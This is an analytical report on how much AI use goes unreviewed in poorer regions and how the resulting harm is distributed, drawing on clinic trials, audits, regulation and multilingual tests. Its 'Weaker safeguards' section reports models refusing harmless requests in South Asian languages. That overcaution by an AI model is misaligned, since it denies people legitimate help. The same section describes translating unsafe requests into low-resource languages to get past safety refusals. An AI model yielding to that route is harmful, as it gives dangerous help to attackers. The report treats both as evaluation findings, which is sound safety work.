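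People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better at the task, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations. In one experiment, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 69% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI.

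Newer AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. The same researchers built *AutoAnalysis* (2026), in which AI agents find new experiments on generative AI and add them to a growing collection. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments test the AI by itself. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, so the data probably contain some mistakes.

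These results imply that review helps most where experts are better than the AI. A teaching hospital with good specialists may benefit from having them check the AI's answers, while a clinic with less trained staff may do better by following the AI. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* found that language models did better than local clinicians on written Kenyan cases. It also cites a Rwandan study in which models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale.

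But a written case already contains the relevant facts, whereas a clinician with a real patient has to find them. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of safety. A nurse who slightly lowers average accuracy by rejecting good advice could still prevent a fatal overdose, and most of the experiments weren't designed to detect that.

People may become better reviewers if they find out how cases ended. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 result. It found tentative evidence that combining people and AI worked better in studies that told participants whether their decisions had been right. AI explanations were associated with better results when participants got this feedback and worse results when they didn't. A nurse who never finds out which of her patients had tuberculosis has little chance to learn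 when the software is wrong. Phoning patients a week later might therefore improve review more than another course on AI.

### AI that checks the clinician

A clinic can use AI to check its clinicians' work as an alternative to human review of AI. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most patients. Its AI Consult tool reads the officer's notes during the visit and shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer must acknowledge a red alert before continuing but makes every decision, so the AI has very little autonomy.

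*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave half its clinicians AI Consult. A panel of 108 doctors then rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it, so even the improved care was far from good.

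At first the officers often ignored the tool. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the comparison group, where officers couldn't see the alerts. Penda then appointed enthusiastic colleagues as coaches and showed each officer how they compared with the others, and the rate fell to 20%. OpenAI, which makes the model behind AI Consult, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

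The study also gives some evidence against the fear that AI erodes skill. The share of visits in which the tool's first response included a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among officers who could see the alerts, but not among the others. The officers who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid common mistakes, perhaps because the AI commented on their work instead of doing it for them. But some may only have learned what to write in the notes to avoid an alert, and the study didn't test how they worked after losing the tool.

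*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of AI Consult at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result was compatible with no effect. Notes by officers with the tool contained more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans, and the panel linked no serious harm to the AI.

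The trial also shows that this kind of checking can fail because officers disregard good advice, rather than trusting bad advice as the Pakistani doctors did. Experts considered about 92% of 1,000 red alerts mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Yet officers fully followed only 19.5% of the alerts, and the experts thought the officers' response was justified in just 28.4% of cases. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool.

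AI Consult cost about $0.04 per patient, much less than any human reviewer would cost. But Penda had digital records, regular audits and managers who followed up unresolved alerts, and most rural clinics have none of these. The tool can't help where no clinician sees the patient. It substitutes for a senior doctor who checks a junior one's work, but it still depends on management, which is scarce in the same places as senior doctors.

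### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

An organisation can save expert time by sending people only the cases that software marks as risky. At Penda, the doctors on the panel found a treatment error in 68.1% of visits where AI Consult's last response on treatment was red and 33.6% where it was green. For diagnosis, the figures were 46.2% and 20.5%. A senior doctor who read only the red cases would find more errors in the same time than one who chose cases at random, but she would miss those in the green cases. The colours did not help predict errors in choosing laboratory tests and other investigations. Clinicians made all of these errors, and software may be worse at recognising its own errors.

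*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system for SNAP, the American food aid programme, in which an AI flags cases that may contain a payment error and staff review them. If the AI flags 60% of the errors it can detect, 17 jurisdictions reach the target when staff review only flagged cases, and 25 do when staff also carry out ordinary reviews of other cases. If it flags all the errors it can detect, the numbers are 21 and 27. Flagging 60% of detectable errors with some ordinary review therefore did better than flagging all of them without it, because some kinds of error never produce a flag. The same reasoning supports testing some of the people whom tuberculosis software clears.

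AI can also make each reviewer faster. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court issues when the defendant doesn't respond. With an AI assistant that pointed to the relevant passages, their accuracy rose by 6% and they took over 25% less time. At that speed, three reviewers can do the work of four. The study found no sign that reviewers overlooked more with the assistant, but there is a danger that they stop reading anything it doesn't point to.

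### Reviewers in another city or country

Remote review is easiest when the reviewer can see most of the evidence on a screen, as with an X-ray, and harder when she has to judge a whole consultation from notes. The 108 doctors who rated Penda's visits worked from notes like these. They came from around the world, 29 of them from Kenya, and received training, examples of each score and information about what the clinics could offer.

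Korom and colleagues had two doctors rate each of 1,387 visits, and the doctors often disagreed about whether there had been an error. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.22 for treatment errors and 0.23 for diagnosis errors. A remote reviewer's verdict on a difficult case may therefore depend heavily on who is on duty, though two doctors in the same clinic might disagree as often.

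Review also causes delay, which seems to have made patients in Rwanda less likely to follow up on eye referrals. Remote reviewers can work for anybody, so a hospital in Malawi has to compete for them with hospitals in richer countries. A health ministry with little money may therefore still have too few reviewers.

### Safer defaults from suppliers

A supplier can make a product safer for thousands of clinics with one change. For example, it can block an agent from sending a payment without a second confirmation, or have software reject a blurred X-ray instead of guessing. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give a reason to put more of the duty on suppliers. Developers know their model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and users often don't know those weaknesses. A supplier may keep a risk confidential or be unaware of it, and some risks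 appear only when a customer combines several companies' products. Reed and colleagues studied British and European regulation, but a district hospital without engineers is even less able to find such risks than a London bank.

The design of an AI tool can also help people notice its mistakes. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested two versions of an AI assistant for people who report illegal content online. The conventional version recommended an option and explained why. The "evaluative" version presented evidence for and against the options and left the choice to the user. When the AI was wrong, people using the evaluative version chose the correct legal provision more often. Suppliers may hesitate to offer such designs, because early evidence cited by Mitchell and colleagues suggests that users like them less.

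Default settings fail when the supplier chose them for somewhere else. In South Africa, CAD4TB missed cases at the manufacturer's threshold that it would have flagged at a lower one. Penda had to stop AI Consult from recommending tests that Penda's clinics couldn't do, and an early version produced so many red alerts about missing details that officers would have begun to ignore them. A clinic that can't make such changes depends on the supplier to make them, and a bad default affects every customer at once.

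### Relying on another country's regulator

A small country can also use a foreign regulator's assessment instead of doing its own, a practice called regulatory reliance that many countries already follow for medicines. WHO's list of approved tuberculosis software has a similar effect, because a health ministry can choose from it without testing each product. Both approaches allow a few experts to serve many countries.

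However, an approval is only valid for the conditions that the regulator considered. These include the patients, and the British COVID-19 model that did badly in Vietnam shows how much accuracy can depend on them. They also include supervision. If a European regulator approves a program as an aid for radiologists, it has assessed the program and the radiologist together, so the approval does not cover a clinic that uses the program without a radiologist. A foreign permit also does not always mean that a regulator has judged a product to be safe, since Utah allowed its prescription pilot partly to find out whether it was.

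A ministry could therefore accept foreign evidence on matters that don't vary by country, such as cybersecurity, and run its own small test of accuracy. It should also ask who was supposed to be monitoring the software, a question that takes no technical skill to ask.

### Contracts and regular checks

Buyers can make the same test a condition of purchase. An agency with the technical staff that the World Bank recommends could make payment depend on accuracy among local patients. It could also require the supplier to announce updates, hand over records of the AI's decisions and let the agency change important settings. Small countries could negotiate jointly, since a supplier might be less willing to refuse these terms to a group of ministries than to a single one.

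Checking a sample needs far fewer experts than reviewing every case. If a radiologist examines 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would make no errors in 300 cases only about 5% of the time. At five minutes per case, checking the sample takes 25 hours, while reviewing 50,000 cases a year would take more than 4,000 hours, or about two full-time jobs. Software can also monitor an AI system continuously, but it makes mistakes too, and somebody still has to respond to its warnings.

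Such audits protect only later patients, and only if the agency can make the supplier fix the problem or can stop using the product. An agency that has lost its paper forms and the staff who knew how to use them may feel unable to do either. The plan for switching the AI off is therefore as important as the audit, and the agency has to write it before signing the contract.

### When the law requires a reviewer

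Governments could require a person to review every important decision. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, with people able to interpret the output, guard against automation bias and override the system. Mitchell and colleagues object that such frameworks barely address whether anyone can realistically do this for each decision.

In a country with one radiologist per million people, a law like this could fail to produce real review. With the 200 X-rays a day of the earlier example, a radiologist would have less than two and a half minutes for each and might end up signing whatever the software suggests. The hospital would then pay for review and get almost none, while patients and judges would believe that a doctor had checked. Reed and colleagues see the same risk of rubber-stamping in rich countries, where they expect organisations to counter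 it through training and better procedures, but neither would give this radiologist more time.

Regulators could also be measuring the wrong thing, because careless review can make an AI look safer. In Utah, Legion's AI passes only if physicians agree with more than 98% of its first decisions. If the AI erred 5% of the time and physicians never rejected a correct decision, those who caught every error would agree with 95% of its decisions and the AI would fail, while those who caught only a third of the errors would agree with more than 98% and it would pass. Regulators could avoid rewarding careless review by planting some errors and requiring reviewers to catch a minimum share of them.

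Mandatory oversight can also keep local firms out of the market. Suppose complying with the rules costs every company $100,000 a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a foreign supplier that earns $100 million and 20% for a local start-up that earns $500,000. The start-up may be the only company with software that works well in the local language. If it closes, people may turn to a general chatbot that no regulator has examined.

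Exempting small firms would keep them in business, but a company with five employees can run software that makes decisions about a million people. A better exemption would depend on how many decisions the software makes and how much harm a wrong one can do. It would let a crop adviser with 2,000 users start without a compliance department but still require one for a lender that scores half the country.

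## How the harm would be distributed

How much harm a region suffers depends on how many AI decisions nobody reviews, but also on how often the AI is wrong, how much damage each error does and how much of the loss is compensated.

### Five factors that multiply

The expected harm from unreviewed AI, per person per year, is

*n* × (1 − *r*) × *p* × *L* × *s*,

where, as before, *r* is the share of uses that somebody reviews, *p* the AI's error rate and *L* the loss from an error. The new terms are *n*, the number of AI uses that affect the person, and *s*, the share of the loss that nobody ever repairs. A repair could be compensation, a corrected decision, or treatment that comes late but still works. The table uses invented values.

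| | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| AI uses per person | 10 | 2 |
| Share unreviewed | 30% | 45% |
| Error rate | 4% | 6% |
| Loss per error | 1 | 1 |
| Share of loss never repaired | 50% | 90% |
| Expected harm per use | 0.006 | 0.024 |
| Expected harm per person | 0.060 | 0.049 |

Each use of AI does about four times as much expected harm in the poorer region as in the richer one. The unreviewed share and the error rate are each 1.5 times as high, and the unrepaired share is 1.8 times as high. Each difference is modest, but together they multiply to about 4 (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.8). Harm per person is still lower in the poorer region, because people there use AI only a fifth as much. If their use rose from 2 to about 2.5 and nothing else changed, harm per person would be the same in both regions.

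Americans use Claude 18 times as much as Nigerians do, so they would bear more of the harm even if each use were four times as harmful in Nigeria. But for phone lending in Kenya, greater harm per use may already outweigh lower use, so it makes more sense to compare one kind of use at a time than to add them all together.

The example also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only 42%, as clinicians in the Kenyan study seemed to, harm per person rises to 0.141 in the richer region and 0.083 in the poorer one. Each use is then about three times as harmful in the poorer region as in the richer one, instead of four times. Weak reviewers make more difference in the richer region because they check more of its decisions.

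Regional averages can understate the harm, though. Suppose half the poorer region's AI use is in cities, where the error rate is 2% and 20% of uses go unreviewed, and half is in villages, where the figures are 10% and 70%. The averages are still 6% and 45%, but harm per person is now 0.067, more than in the richer region, because errors are most common where review is least common.

### Errors in languages with little training data

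Language is probably the best-documented reason to expect more errors in poorer regions. Models learn from text, and most of the available text is in a few languages. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* that African languages supplied less than 0.5% of the documents in a large collection of non-English web pages. On seven tasks, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 averaged 81.0 in English and 67.0 across 14 African languages.

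That model is from 2025, and the best models have since closed most of the gap. An earlier version of Anthropic's developer guide *Multilingual support* reported that Claude Opus 4.1's score in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, was 80.3% of its English score on a general knowledge test. The current version reports 98.5% for Claude Fable 5.2 on a slightly different test. Claude Haiku 5.5, the cheapest model in the table, reaches 87.0%, compared with 52.7% for Haiku 4.5.

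A model whose Yoruba score is 87% of its English score can make many more mistakes in Yoruba. If it answers 90% of questions correctly in English, it gets 10% wrong in English and about 22% wrong in Yoruba. If its Yoruba score were 98.5% of its English score, it would get about 11% wrong in Yoruba.

Medical tests show a similar split between models. For *HealMed* (2026), 23 doctors and other medical experts prepared and checked 1,000 questions in each of nine languages. The five proprietary models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, were only 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points less accurate in Thai, Swahili and Zulu than in the other six languages, which have more training data. The gap reached 26.8 points among the nine other models, none of which averaged more than 60% in the three lower-resource languages. The three specialised medical models in this group also had large gaps. Most of the loss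 was in Swahili and Zulu, while accuracy in Thai was about the same as in Japanese and Chinese.

A clinic with an unreliable internet connection may have to use a small model that runs on its own computer. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) asked five such models and one leading model about malaria, sickle cell disease and tuberculosis. They asked the questions in English and in Hausa, which tens of millions of people speak in northern Nigeria and the Sahel. In one question, a tuberculosis patient who feels well after two months asks whether he can stop treatment. Two fluent Hausa speakers marked the answers against Nigerian guidelines, from 2 for a correct answer to −1 for an actively harmful one.

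The small models averaged 1.57 in English and −0.03 in Hausa, while the leading model fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. Between 25% and 38% of the small models' Hausa answers were harmful, depending on how one treats garbled answers, compared with 5% of their English ones. One small model answered some of the Hausa questions in Swahili. The study had just 12 questions in each language, and the two markers often disagreed about what counted as harmful.

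A Hausa speaker's risk therefore seems to depend less on her language than on which model her clinic can afford and keep running. These studies did not record which models clinics use, so it is a guess that poorer regions rely more on the weak ones.

### Weaker safeguards

Models also refuse dangerous requests less reliably in these languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which researchers translated unsafe English requests into languages with little training data. The share that got past a leading model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. The paper also cites a 2024 study that found harmful answers about three times as likely in such languages as in well-resourced ones, even when the user meant no harm.

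Newer results suggest a smaller gap. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 75 safety prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 (9.3%) across the other five languages. With only 75 prompts, the true English rate could still be as high as 4%, and software both translated the prompts and marked the answers.

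A group of government AI institutes, including Kenya's, ran a larger test of two open models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' safeguards in nine other languages were within roughly 10–15% of their English level. In Kiswahili, the models produced more gibberish and sometimes gave a warning followed by part of the harmful instructions.

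*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages and found that safety judgements on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If this means that all 12 languages had to agree, the judgements could still be fairly consistent, since a model that gave the usual result 84% of the time in each language would score about the same. Some models also refused harmless requests in these languages, which denies people the benefits of AI without making them safer. *UbuntuGuard* (2026) found that filters that screen a model's answers scored highest in English, so an English test overstates how well they protect speakers of African languages.

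Poorer countries can't easily run these tests on their own. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data, but there is no record of it running a model. African teams that designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, funding and access to models were at most partly independent.

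### Losses that a household can't absorb

The example sets the loss per error at 1 in both regions, but whether the losses are equal depends on how they are measured. In dollars, an error often costs less where incomes are low. As a share of income, it may cost much more. A wrongly refused payment of $50 is 5% of a year's income for someone who earns $1,000 and 0.1% for someone who earns $50,000. In the example, a loss per error about 23% larger in the poorer region would be enough to make harm per person equal.

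CGAP's *Beyond Account Access* reports that only 56% of adults in low- and middle-income countries can raise emergency money within 30 days, a share that has not improved since 2021. In the survey, emergency money means 5% of the country's national income per head, about the size of the loss in the low-income example. According to the World Bank (2025), about 55% could find extra money in an emergency or cover two months of expenses after losing their main income. These figures exclude rich countries, so they show that many households are vulnerable but not how much more vulnerable than households elsewhere.

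Insurance could compensate people for some losses without a court case. But the World Bank describes social insurance coverage in developing countries as generally low, so someone who loses work because of a software error may receive no benefits.

### Who can put a mistake right

The World Bank describes a case in which a government's AI system denied a 67-year-old widow her subsidised food grain because it misidentified her late husband, a street vendor, as a restaurant owner who shared part of his name. Journalists and campaigners later found that thousands of people had lost benefits through similar flawed decisions. Restoring the widow's grain would only partly make up for her loss, because she went months without it.

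Almost all of the 121 economies in a World Bank database have a data protection law, but only 43 require organisations to tell people about automated decisions they might want to contest. Enforcing such laws takes money, and 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries. Regulators have a reason to say they need more money, but that is true at every income level.

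Rich countries don't enforce their rules well either. In the World Bank's assessment of 53 economies, every income group fell short of the minimum the Bank considers necessary for enforcement. The European Union has postponed most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027. Colorado and Texas let companies defend themselves against liability by showing that they follow a voluntary risk standard.

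The quality of courts doesn't closely track national income either. The World Justice Project (2025) ranks 143 countries on the rule of law, using the experiences of more than 215,000 people and surveys of legal experts. *U.S. drops to 112th out of 143 countries* (National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel, 2025) reports that the United States came 112th on how accessible and affordable its civil courts are. *Rwanda leads Africa in rule of law* (The New Times) reports that Rwanda came 39th on the overall index and first in its income group. Because the American rank covers civil courts and the Rwandan rank covers the whole legal system, they don't show that a Rwandan patient would get better redress than an American one.

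They do make it unsafe to assume that victims always recover less in poorer countries. If victims in both regions of the example recovered only half their losses, each use would be only 2.25 times as harmful in the poorer region. Use there would have to reach about 4.4 per person, rather than 2.5, before total harm exceeded that in the richer region.

### Why incident records are a poor map

Counting known incidents in each country is an unreliable way to find out where AI does harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes together how often people report harm, how much they use AI and how much harm each use does. They counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both sources rely mainly on news reports.

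A harm has to pass six filters to enter a database. Somebody must detect it, realise that AI was involved, make a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each filter lets through 80% of the harms that reach it in a rich region and 50% in a poor one. Then 26% of harms in the rich region and 1.6% in the poor one would enter the database. With 1,000 harms in the rich region and 3,200 in the poor one, the database would contain 262 incidents from the rich region and 50 from the poor one.

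The real databases do look lopsided. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that three countries accounted for 60% of incidents in AIAAIC, another public collection. Those countries may also use a lot of AI, so the figure alone doesn't prove bias. But *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that almost all the news reports in the AI Incident Database are in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analysed 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases overrepresent large English-speaking AI companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children but did not record the country, so it could not show where the children lived.

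Heavy news coverage can also inflate the count. The OECD monitor groups articles that appear within four days of each other, so a scandal that stays in the news for months may count as several incidents. Mandatory reporting would help, but as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had passed laws requiring reports specifically about AI, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Those laws are narrow and do not require regulators to publish the reports.

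Mengesha and colleagues recommend asking a narrow question that defines the group, the exposure and the harm. For tuberculosis screening, one could ask how many of the people the software cleared in Lesotho turned out to have the disease within a year. They also recommend comparing trends, because a reporting bias that stays constant partly cancels out. This makes incident databases more useful for tracking harm within one country than for comparing Nigeria with the United States.

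### Harm that crosses borders

Weak oversight in one country can hurt people in another. An attacker who takes over a poorly secured server in a district office can use it to attack a bank abroad and hide where the attack came from. If the office runs an AI agent with access to its email and files, the attacker may gain control of them too. The office has little reason to pay for security that mainly protects foreigners. The World Bank reports that deepfakes and mass phishing spread quickly in developing countries because of weak security and enforcement, but it describes harm within those countries. How much harm from AI crosses borders is unknown.

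Weak safeguards in one language can also harm people in other countries, because attackers can use whichever language a model guards least well, whatever language their victims speak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, notes in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that tests of advanced cyberattack abilities and of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are especially concentrated in English. A supplier that neglects Hausa because few Hausa speakers are paying customers may therefore put people in London at risk.

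Harm can also hit many countries at once if they depend on the same model. Suppose that 100 clinics each have a 1% chance per year of a serious AI failure that harms 50 patients. If the clinics use unrelated systems, the chance that five or more fail in the same year is about 0.3%. If they all use one model that fails everywhere or nowhere, there is a 1% chance each year that it harms 5,000 patients. The average is 50 patients a year in both cases, but hospitals that could treat 50 extra patients may be unable to treat 5,000, and the supplier may go bankrupt before compensating them. When the clinics all fail together, a larger share of the harm may therefore go untreated or uncompensated.

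A shared model also has advantages. A failure in 100 clinics is easier to notice than a failure in one, and the supplier can fix it everywhere with a single update. But if the model fails only in Hausa, a supplier that mostly hears from English-speaking customers may take a long time to find out. Switching the model off while the supplier works on a fix would also do more harm where no radiologist can take over.

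### Who gains and who pays

The supplier, the organisation that uses the AI and the person it affects may all be in different countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a clinic buys X-ray readings from a foreign supplier for $1 each. Each reading is worth $3 to the clinic and costs the supplier $0.20 to produce. Errors cost patients an average of $2.50 per reading, and the clinic compensates them for 10% of that.

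| | Gain or loss per reading |
|---|---|
| Foreign supplier | +$0.80 |
| Clinic | +$1.75 |
| Patients | −$2.25 |
| The clinic's country in total | −$0.50 |
| Both countries together | +$0.30 |

The two countries gain overall from the service, but the clinic's country loses. If the supplier had to pay for the patients' remaining loss, it could raise the price to between $2.45 and $2.75. Both the supplier and the clinic would still gain, and patients would lose nothing on average.

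Making a foreign company pay is difficult. In 2025, a Nigerian tribunal upheld a $220 million fine against Meta for breaking consumer, data protection and privacy laws, and Meta then said it might leave the country. Richer countries can have the same problem. Italy has not managed to enforce a €20 million fine against Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company.

Blocking a product may work better than a fine. In January 2026, the Philippines blocked xAI's assistant Grok over sexual images made without people's consent, and lifted the ban five days later, after the company added safeguards. Kenya's data protection regulator suspended Worldcoin, which was scanning people's irises for digital identification. Neither case involved an unreviewed decision, but they suggest what a government can do to a foreign supplier. A country with few paying customers has less leverage, and if the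 supplier leaves, patients may lose a service they have no other way to get.

### Benefits beside harms

Poorer regions can still be better off with AI even if each use does more harm there. Suppose that each use in the earlier example brings a benefit of 0.02 in the richer region and 0.05 in the poorer one, where the alternative is often no service. After subtracting harm, each use is worth 0.014 in the richer region and about 0.026 in the poorer one. But people in the richer region use AI five times as much, so their net benefit per person is still larger, at 0.14 compared with 0.05.

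The World Bank expects productivity to rise much less in developing economies than in advanced ones if their use of AI and the kinds of work people do stay the same. It also warns that benefits take time, while harm can spread as soon as an organisation adds AI to an existing service. AI could therefore do more harm than good at first in poorer regions. Tuberculosis screening is an exception, since it finds additional cases as soon as it starts.

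The benefits and harms may fall on different people. In a country where a lender's software works well in English but badly in Hausa, educated borrowers in the capital could get cheaper loans while farmers in the north are wrongly refused more often. A national average might show a gain even though the farmers lost.

Okolo (2024), in *Examining AI in Low and Middle-Income Countries*, expects the negative effects of AI to be "most pronounced" in countries with less AI development and little capacity to regulate it. Researchers have measured some of the factors behind this prediction, but not the harm itself.

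| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| People in poorer regions use AI less | Measured in usage records and surveys |
| Many models make more errors in languages with little training data | Measured on test questions, not in everyday use |
| Many households in poorer countries can't absorb a loss | Measured in surveys, for losses of any kind |
| Regulators in poorer countries are shorter of money | Measured from the regulators' own answers |
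| Poorer regions review a smaller share of AI decisions | Inferred from the shortage of experts and from how people delegate in chat |
| Victims in poorer regions recover less of their loss | Inferred, with large differences between countries |
| Each use of AI does more harm in poorer regions | Inferred by combining the claims above |
| Weak oversight in poorer regions harms people elsewhere | Inferred from how cyberattacks and shared models work |

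Okolo may well be right that each use of AI does more harm in poorer countries. But people there use AI much less, which suggests that harm per person is lower for now, except perhaps from services they already use heavily, such as phone lending.
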